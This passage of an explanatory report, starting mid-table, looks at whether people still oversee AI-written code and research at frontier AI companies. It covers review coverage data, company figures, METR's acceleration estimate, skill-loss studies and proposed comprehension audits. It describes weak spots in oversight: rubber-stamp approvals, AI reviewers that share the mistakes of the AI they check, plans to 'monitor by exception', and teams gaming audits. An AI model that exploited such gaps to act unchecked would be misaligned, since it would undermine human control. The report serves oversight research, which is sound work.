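| **Risk** | Actions that AI may take without approval; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; AI's failure rate in experiments | Defects in AI work, whether or not reviewers find them |
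| **Control** | Time spent reviewing; the five attention proxies; share of AI failures that people put right in experiments | Defects that reviewers missed |

Some measures belong in more than one place. A retrospective covers both cells on the right if the company records when it found each defect. The experiment covers both cells on the left. Chan and colleagues link the comparison of teams to oversight demand, because AI work still needs overseeing if people can improve it. The share of failures that people correct also indicates how well they meet that demand.

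The permission list is also hard to classify, because removing an approval step both increases what AI can do alone and removes a safeguard. It is still mainly a risk indicator, because it shows where the company requires human approval, not whether the approvers notice problems.

Human interventions are the hardest measure to classify as a risk or control indicator. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests using the frequency of human review or intervention to gauge how much people delegate to AI. Fewer interventions would then mean more delegation, which is a risk. For Bodkin and colleagues, less probing by people may mean less attention, which is a weaker control. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead uses interventions to show how much steering agents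 need to succeed.

If interventions halve in a year, the staff may be delegating more, they may have stopped paying attention, or the agents may be making fewer mistakes. To find out, the company could ask an expert to check a random sample of the work in which nobody intervened. If the expert finds few defects, people probably had little to correct, but if there are many, they should have intervened more often.

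The researchers also use "leading" in different senses. Chan and colleagues call many of their own metrics lagging because they measure automation that has already occurred, and warn that there may be little time left to act once the numbers look worrying. Toner and colleagues similarly treat tests of AI's capabilities as leading and signs from inside companies as trailing, because AI can do a task before companies adopt it for that task. Both groups classify measures by how early they can warn of automation.

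A company that wants to prevent harm from unchecked AI work has more time, because reviewers may start to skim after automation arrives but before a serious defect gets through. A drop in the time they spend on each change could therefore still be an early warning. Bodkin and colleagues describe their proxies as leading indicators of reduced oversight and criticise the earlier metrics as lagging. The two sets differ less than those labels suggest, because the inspection proxy and the earlier proposal to track researchers' time both include how long people spend looking at AI output.

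No single measure is enough, and Chan and colleagues recommend using several together. They would be especially concerned if companies used AI more in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased. This combination comes close to pairing a KRI with a KCI. However, defects could increase because the AI had got worse or because the reviewers had, and the catch rate would help distinguish between these causes.

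### Who would see the results

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and fear of government intervention might lead them to understate how much they had automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could check the results or run the surveys. Comparing companies would also require shared definitions, because one company might count a quick glance as a review while another counted only a detailed audit.

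Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. They consider AI's part in high-stakes decisions a promising candidate, although this information could reveal a company's strategy. They don't name defect retrospectives as a candidate for reporting to governments. The results of those retrospectives could expose poor oversight, so outsiders have reason to want them even though companies have reason to keep them private.

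Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how well the company oversees its agents' actions. OpenAI also publishes figures on agents' work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company's metrics measure whether staff understand that work.

### How much is too much?

Chan and colleagues do not set a level at which the oversight gap becomes unacceptable. More oversight can slow research and cost money, and people disagree about how much of either to accept for safety. They avoid this disagreement by studying changes in oversight demand rather than its absolute level. A company could therefore use the metrics to learn that its reviewers were finding fewer defects than last year, but not whether last year's reviewing was good enough.

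Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking what value of such metrics would indicate excessive risk. They acknowledge that their own proxies also have no clear value below which comprehension has degraded, and they attach consequences to audit results instead. If a team's review comments per line fell by half, an auditor might question the team, but the fall alone would not require the company to slow its agents down.

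## What do the figures published so far show?

Most signs of attention are visible only in a company's private transcripts, but anyone can count reviews on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Bodkin and colleagues did this for AI projects. Another group obtained the internal records of a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published figures, mostly about how much work AI does.

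### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories, or stores of code, belonging to 224 organisations, of which 179 mainly develop AI and 45 are larger organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The repositories accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 code changes each quarter.

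For each accepted change, the researchers checked whether a person other than its author had reviewed it within eight weeks. They also looked for traces of AI, such as the signature some coding agents add to their work. By spring 2026, they found traces in 17% of proposed changes. The true share of changes made with AI is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

Forty-two accounts are in a separate group because each had 300 or more changes accepted in at least one quarter. People use automation tools, with or without AI, to submit changes in bulk through such accounts. The table combines the study's monthly figures into quarters.

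| Who submitted the change | Reviewed by a person, January–March 2024 | Reviewed by a person, April–June 2026 | Share of accepted changes, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 78% | 79% | 68% |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | No such changes | 70% | 17% |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 22% | 15% |
| All accounts | 76% | 69% | 100% |

Nearly all of the overall decline in review coverage comes from the high-volume accounts. They submitted about 5% of accepted changes in early 2024 and 15% two years later, and people reviewed a much smaller share of their changes. Without these accounts, coverage fell by only about half a percentage point.

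Even the drop for high-volume accounts depends on which repositories one counts. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people reviewed about 49% of these accounts' changes in early 2024, 34% in early 2026 and 46% that spring. Much of the larger drop therefore comes from repositories that were new or only sometimes active.

The gap between AI-assisted changes and other changes also depends on the method. The table counts every change equally, so a few busy repositories can dominate the result. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated an average that gives more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. The gap disappears on that measure, with human review rates in June 2026 of 78.1% for AI-assisted changes and 78.2% for the others.

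Counting every change equally shows how much AI-assisted code has had human review. The weighted average is better for judging whether a typical contributor's project reviews AI-assisted changes less often, and it suggests that such a project does not. The equal count gives a lower figure because projects that accept many AI-assisted changes relative to their number of contributors review a smaller share of them.

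### Do fewer comments mean less attention?

Review coverage includes one-click approvals, so Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments reviewers left on specific lines of code. In early 2024 reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. The researchers think this suggests that reviewers were paying less attention.

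The rate would also fall if people wrote more code and reviewers left the same number of comments. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If the number of comments had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level (1 ÷ 2.83), slightly lower than either figure in the study.

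That comparison mixes two samples. The 183% figure comes from 337 regular contributors and includes code that projects never accepted, while the comment rates cover all accepted changes that a person reviewed, except those from high-volume accounts. The comparison shows only that growth in code could explain the whole decline.

The study's appendix allows a better test, because it gives the number of lines and reviewed changes behind each month's comment rate. From these one can calculate the size of the average reviewed change and how many comments it received:

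| | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per reviewed change | Comments per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.11 | 1.44 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the average change grew by 65% where the researchers detected no AI and more than doubled where they did. Most of the fall in comments relative to length therefore comes from longer changes, and the rest from fewer comments on each change.

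This could still mean that reviewers pay less attention, since a longer change usually gives a careful reader more to question. But the code may have become cleaner, or automated reviewers may have raised the routine points first. The study also counts lines in software-generated files, which few people would read closely in any year. We can't distinguish these explanations from comments alone, and would have to know how many errors the reviewers missed.

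The rate also fell by more than half for changes without detected AI, so AI may not explain the whole decline. Some of those changes probably contain undetected AI-written code. Regular contributors with no detected AI use also submitted 2.3 times as much code as before.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data on the reviewers, though from only one company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

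The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI may not have caused the entire increase. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was a gain of about 1.5 times.

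The total number of changes grew even faster, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages don't show how much work the reviewers did. The table shows the percentages applied to the growing number of changes, starting from 100 in early 2025.

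| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved the change without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| Nobody reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, even though the share with comments almost halved. But the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem more likely to have run short of time than to have lost interest. They resemble the engineer who reads six changes properly and approves the other eighteen unread, although some reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

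Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-authored changes less scrutiny than other changes. He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. People were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones, left about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. This agrees with the weighted average from the open-source projects. Changes at this company received less review overall because there were too many for the available reviewers, and towards the end of the study the company began letting automated tools approve some of them.

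### What reversals can and cannot reveal

The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, whereas it might have risen if thinner review had let through a lot of bad code. Reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, but changes rose to 1.8 times.

He and colleagues also looked for later bug fixes. In the one or two weeks after the company accepted an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but do not rule out slower or less visible damage.

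A developer reverses a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides undoing it is easier than repairing it. Reversals are therefore a reasonable way to detect changes that break a product soon after release, but a poor way to detect a security hole no attacker has found or a design that will be hard to modify next year. Developers may also have to repair a change rather than reverse it once others have built on it.

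Mistakes in research can be even harder to see. Software that fills in missing test scores with invented values may run for months without a visible fault, as in Bodkin and colleagues' fictional audit, and nobody would reverse it until someone asked the right question.

The rate can also improve without anything becoming safer. Suppose developers reverse 20 of 1,000 changes, or 2%. If they then add 1,000 small changes that are unlikely to break anything, the rate falls to 1% even though developers still reversed 20. The rate reported by He and colleagues also counts the changes that reverse earlier ones, so it does not show whether people undo AI-authored work more often than human work.

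A steady reversal rate does not show what is preventing failures. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, AI may have written code with fewer defects, or human comments may never have prevented many reversals. Any of these would be good news about the product, at least in the short run, but none would show that the company's engineers could still judge the code if the automated reviewers failed.

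Google's chief executive cites a similar figure in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, presenting a one-third drop in code rollbacks as evidence that people are writing better code with AI. A rollback restores an earlier version of software after a problem. A drop in the total number of rollbacks would be more impressive than a drop in the share of changes rolled back, since AI has probably increased the number of changes. Either would have the same limits as a measure of human review.

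### How much work AI does at OpenAI

OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday is eight hours, so agents ran for almost 25 hours for each day a researcher worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a tenth of researchers more than $7,000.

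A researcher who spent two hours a day checking this work would have to cover more than 12 hours of agent activity in each hour. But running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check. An agent that monitors a training run all night may leave a one-line report, while another may write a thousand lines of code in ten minutes. OpenAI found that both monitoring and coding had grown since January.

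Researchers also ask each other for help less often. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where colleagues could get help with experiments. Attendance has declined, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents are good at solving problems with experiments, which is probably right. But the sessions also let a second person look at the work and ask what it was for.

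OpenAI does report how often people step in. It sorted tasks by how long a person would need to complete them and used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Agents therefore still needed a good deal of steering on longer tasks.

This figure does not measure how well people evaluated the results. An intervention might be finding a subtle flaw in an experiment or just remembering to mention where the data was. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it would leave out a task where a researcher evaluated an agent's analysis well, saw that it was hopeless and threw it away.

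OpenAI reduces one source of error by leaving out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. To measure how well people evaluate the agent's work, it would also need to know whether they intervened when the agent was wrong and left it alone when it was right.

### Review as a bottleneck at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. To give every line as much human attention as before, each engineer would have to spend eight times as long on review. Anthropic warns that the number of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to deal with the extra lines.

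The company has responded by having Claude review every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. In a retrospective test, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai website. This is one of the few published figures that resembles a catch rate, but it measures the AI reviewer and does not show what share of errors Anthropic's engineers find. All of the bugs in the test had already escaped the checks used at the time, so the result shows what the AI could have added to those checks.

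Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and presents this as evidence that Claude's code works. Its success rate also partly depends on whether staff had to correct Claude, because another copy of Claude counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly completed the tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

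Claude has almost certainly improved, as it has on other tests. But if engineers also became less attentive, they would have made fewer corrections, and some flawed sessions would have counted as successes.

A later Anthropic report by Bodkin and colleagues, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The person could do all three by looking only at the results, without understanding how Claude produced them.

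Most of the evidence about whether people inside these companies still read the code is anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee in *When AI builds itself* describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. These remarks show that some people have this problem, but not how common it is.

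### Human input at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI already wrote most of its production code. The 88% figure helps measure how far AI can work alone, but it doesn't show how many changes people reviewed, since a person can steer a change without reading the result or review one that needed no steering.

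The three companies also shouldn't be ranked by these figures, because one could look more automated than another simply by using a different unit. OpenAI counts interventions in successful tasks of a certain length, Anthropic estimates shares of research work, and Google DeepMind counts code changes.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since said that AI's help in building new models is driving the company's recent gains, and that Google will keep human oversight of the process (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The October figure is of little use for checking that promise, since a fall could mean either that the models are better or that staff are less involved.

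### Can employees' own estimates fill the gap?

Staff surveys about how AI has changed their work may not be reliable. METR judged the one in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report to be weak evidence, and its reviewers found that the summary of the results had counted one missing answer as a negative one. They also thought the report's wider argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. They recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that could give earlier warning.

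METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model at the time, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research by itself. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and wrote a second review covering the expected changes.

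In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR was then able to compare employees' impressions with company data when it examined Anthropic's internal research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had access to results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

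METR's estimate for the company as a whole was far lower. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

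Both numbers could be roughly right. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 55 hours of that work 12 times faster. Those 55 hours shrink to under five, but the other 45 remain, so the project takes about 50 hours and the company moves only twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic uses to explain why human review became a bottleneck. The 55 hours are hypothetical, and METR measured the improvement in models rather than hours of work, so the calculation shows only that the two estimates need not conflict.

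The polls give reason for caution about using self-reports to measure human evaluation. Employees may misjudge their own speed, even though they can compare their current output with what they used to finish in a week. They have less to go on when they judge how well they understand an agent's work, because they may not know what they have missed.

### What METR could publish

The faster pace makes the missing figures on review more important. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. Less than three months later, METR's central estimate was that the pace of improvement had doubled. The two figures measure slightly different things, since Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, and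 METR compared the pace with that of the past.

METR's estimate also has weaknesses. It relies heavily on Anthropic's index of benchmark results, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on messier ones. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed on some points, although the organisation believed the pace had doubled.

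Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In his reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about training methods, but it would be a much less persuasive reason to withhold how many errors reviewers find, since a competitor could hardly use that number to build a better model.

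The result also bears on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which includes a doubling in the pace of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy.

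## Can human understanding of AI work be tested directly?

None of these figures shows whether people understand the AI work they approve, and people can review work without understanding it. LeadDev, which publishes for software teams, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in 2026. According to Inc. Russia, 82% said staff still manually review most or all AI-written code, but only 26% were confident they understood it as well as human-written code, and 58% understood only its general purpose.

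Reviewers can also be wrong about how much they understand, so asking them whether they understood a change is not enough. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that when people write all the code, those who don't understand it can't contribute to it. A reviewer of an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests gets no such sign that they don't understand it, and may approve it mistakenly believing that they do.

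### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that anyone responsible for AI-assisted work must keep a minimum understanding of it, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone above the threshold can find errors in an AI's output even when it sounds convincing, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure if something goes wrong, and recognise when to stop because evidence is missing or the risk is too high. Someone who lacks any one of these abilities is below the threshold, however good they are at the others.

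People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. A developer, for example, must be able to explain what the code assumes and how it could fail, but can forget the language's exact syntax.

Lin and colleagues propose regularly testing people without AI help, because they may have to reason for themselves when the AI is wrong or unavailable. A developer might have to diagnose a planted bug or trace the cause of a past incident, and a doctor might review a patient's chart that contains deliberate errors. If people fail, their employer should change how they work with the AI, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

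Lin and colleagues call this a threshold because they expect oversight to collapse suddenly. While the work is routine, AI makes up for gaps in people's understanding, which show only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they don't measure such a collapse or say where the threshold lies. Understanding might instead decline gradually, with people missing a few more errors each year. A company would then have to choose a minimum level of understanding, because there would be no natural threshold.

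The checks could also become a formality if a company rewards speed above all, because its staff will give stock answers to get through them. Lin and colleagues recommend asking questions specific to the work, saving them for new, uncertain or high-stakes cases, and counting time spent on verification as good performance.

### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to work with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26 to work without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, then took a quiz about it without AI.

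The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 100 such experiments. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer needs to find errors, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The AI group was not significantly faster.

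An earlier pilot with 20 people found a larger gap in quiz scores (d = 1.7, p = 0.003), and its AI group did finish sooner. But some people without AI lost time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main experiment.

How participants used the assistant seemed to matter. Four had it write all their code, and they took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked it questions to improve their understanding. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the questions may not explain the difference. Still, someone who saw only the finished code would have had trouble telling who understood it.

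Average scores were lower with AI at every level of experience. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

Shen and Tamkin's paper measured what people learned about one library in about an hour. It doesn't show that AI made them slower, though Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber. It also didn't test whether months of supervising AI agents make experienced engineers worse at finding errors. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user.

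*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur et al., 2026) provides some support for that expectation. Among 54 students who built websites, those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. This kind of evidence is new. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) examined a catalogue of 95 experiments on understanding code and found none that had tested people on code they wrote themselves.

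Shen and Tamkin's early pilots also show why an employer couldn't rely on a take-home quiz. In one, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% still did despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors question people in a meeting. The auditors, preferably from outside the company, would spend months there learning its systems and following its plans, code and experiments. They would audit a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment or a new set of training data. One contribution can include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are accountable for all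 of it, however much of it AI did.

The auditors can do only a limited number of audits. They select some contributions because the work is important or new, or because a warning sign such as a drop in review comments suggests that people are less attentive. They select others at random. They prepare their questions before telling the team about the audit, and the meeting must follow soon enough that the team can't learn what it should already have known. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days that is. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold.

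The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Different people can answer different questions, because nobody on a large project knows everything, but each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it.

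The required depth depends on the topic:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

Under the bottom row, contributors only have to know as much about a model's inner workings as the rest of the industry does. This addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models.

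The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows adequate understanding of every aspect they examined. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap in a less important area or if an expert has recently left. It fails if it has one critical gap or a pattern of weak answers about something important. The fictional team whose software filled in missing test scores explained the overall design well but failed because its leader was wrong about how the software treated unfinished runs.

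After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. In the fictional case, the team must find out whether the software passed on the wrong model, correct the scoring, and show the auditors that it now understands the code. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force in the meantime.

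A team can also pass with flawed work. In another invented case, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, reruns the benchmark on a different machine and reports only the second score, which is normal. She can't justify leaving out the odd result, but she can explain what she did, what might have caused it and what she still doesn't know. The auditors pass her team and recommend more careful analysis. A company would still need other checks on whether the work is right.

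### How many audits are enough?

Suppose the auditors choose contributions at random, and a share *f* of all contributions would fail. Each audit then has a probability of 1 − *f* of ending without a failure. The probability that *n* audits all do so is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In every other case the auditors find at least one failure, so:

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

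If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a just over 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.992). If 5% would fail, 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and it would take 90 audits to reach 99% (1 − 0.95^90 ≈ 0.99).

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a company would need for other combinations:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
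|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers hold if the results are independent, meaning that one audit's result doesn't make another's more or less likely. Suppose a quarter of a company's teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If the auditors pick one team at random and audit 17 of its contributions, they have only a 25% chance of finding a failure, because all 17 audits will have the same result. They can avoid this by drawing each contribution at random from the whole company.

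The formula also assumes that auditors grade correctly. If they wrongly failed 2% of the teams that understood their work, 90 audits at a company where every team understood its work would still produce at least one failure about 84% of the time.

A single failure is weak evidence of how common failures are. One failure in 17 random audits is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to almost 29% (a 95% confidence interval). Even 17 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%. A failed audit shows that a team didn't understand something important, but the work may still be fine.

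Auditors who choose cases with warning signs may find problems sooner than those who choose at random, especially if failures are rare. But the company can't use these targeted audits to estimate its overall failure rate, because the auditors chose cases that looked suspicious. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want companies to report targeted and random audits separately.

### Could people game or weaken the audits?

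Contributors might cram before the meeting or recite answers that an AI wrote. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions and the ban on AI-generated answers to make both difficult. They also rule out any effect on performance reviews, so people have less reason to cheat. Forgetting may be a harder problem. Auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work, and an engineer who understood it in March may struggle to explain it in June. Documents from the time can help, but an AI may have written them.

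The auditors may also have reasons to be lenient with the developer. An employee could face pressure not to delay a release, and an outside firm may depend on the developer for income or access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares in-house auditors, outside auditors and a mix of both. Bodkin and colleagues consider mandatory outside audits a strong protection if the developer can't choose the auditor. Such audits may be hard to arrange soon, because few organisations have the expertise and most of them depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

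Access may be less of an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would spend months inside a company and could interview its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators extensive internal access, though neither commitment includes testing what employees understand.

Engineers could also become scapegoats for systems that nobody could realistically follow. Under the proposal, the whole team shares responsibility for understanding the work, and an executive must correct any failure. Lin and colleagues would go further and hold managers accountable for designing jobs that make understanding impossible. These rules are sensible, but they can't stop colleagues from quietly blaming the three people whose answers held up a release.

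Competition may be the most serious threat. A developer that fears falling behind could ask for easier questions, fewer audits or shorter pauses. Bodkin and colleagues answer that leaders also have good reasons to want their staff to understand what they build, and that legal requirements on all developers would be the strongest protection. A company would probably weaken the pause first, because it costs the most. Anthropic's current policy already promises to delay a model in only two competitive situations.

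### Could AI review replace human understanding?

If AI systems could check each other's work reliably, a company might reasonably let its staff stop following the details. Some developers are moving in that direction. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the company was moving towards running hundreds or thousands of agents while people "monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues also point to researchers and a startup, Recursive, that aim to automate AI research without human inspection, though both acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to make this safe.

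Bodkin and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who want to rely on AI review. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They consider approval meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. They would drop the requirement only if a developer could make a strong case that the system was safe without it.

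Lin and colleagues argue that more capable AI can make human oversight more fragile, because when failures are rare, people get less practice at finding them and are less prepared for a serious one. This is a good reason to expect people's skills to decline, but it doesn't show that those skills would still be useful. If an AI reviewer found far more errors than any engineer could, even a well-practised engineer might add nothing. A company could test this by comparing AI working alone with AI working with a person, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

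There isn't much evidence yet. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a finding by TestMu AI, a software-testing company, that 29% of teams that use one AI to review another's code ship code they don't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. This suggests that AI review is correlated with weak understanding, but not that it causes weak understanding or leads to more faults. TestMu AI also has a commercial interest in the subject.

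The case for human understanding is strongest when an AI reviewer might share the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their companies have agents check code that the same systems wrote. A person who understands the code may then be the only independent check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening inside it.

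Someone also has to judge whether the AI reviewers work. The case for human understanding is weaker for routine code that has good tests and is easy to undo. A company could therefore require that people understand its monitoring systems, its training code and its evidence that a model is safe, and accept less understanding of other work. Auditors could support this by spending most of their budget on those three areas.

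### A pilot that nobody has run

Comprehension audits are untested, and by early December 2026 no developer had publicly reported trying one. Other fields have precedents, since regulators examine nuclear plant operators and pilots before licensing them. But those examinations cover well-understood machines, while an audit would cover new research that the auditors would also have to learn.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot at one frontier developer, with at least 22 audits. That would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two outside auditors would work full-time, spending about two weeks learning the company's systems and then doing roughly two audits a week. They would need about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit. The company's staff would need about 150 hours, mostly for four people to attend each 90-minute meeting, plus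 time to train the auditors and give them access. A failure would not require the company to pause anything.

The pilot would succeed if it met these targets:

- Two auditors who grade separately agree on at least 90% of the ratings for each topic.
- They also agree at least 90% of the time on whether a team has any minor gaps in a topic.
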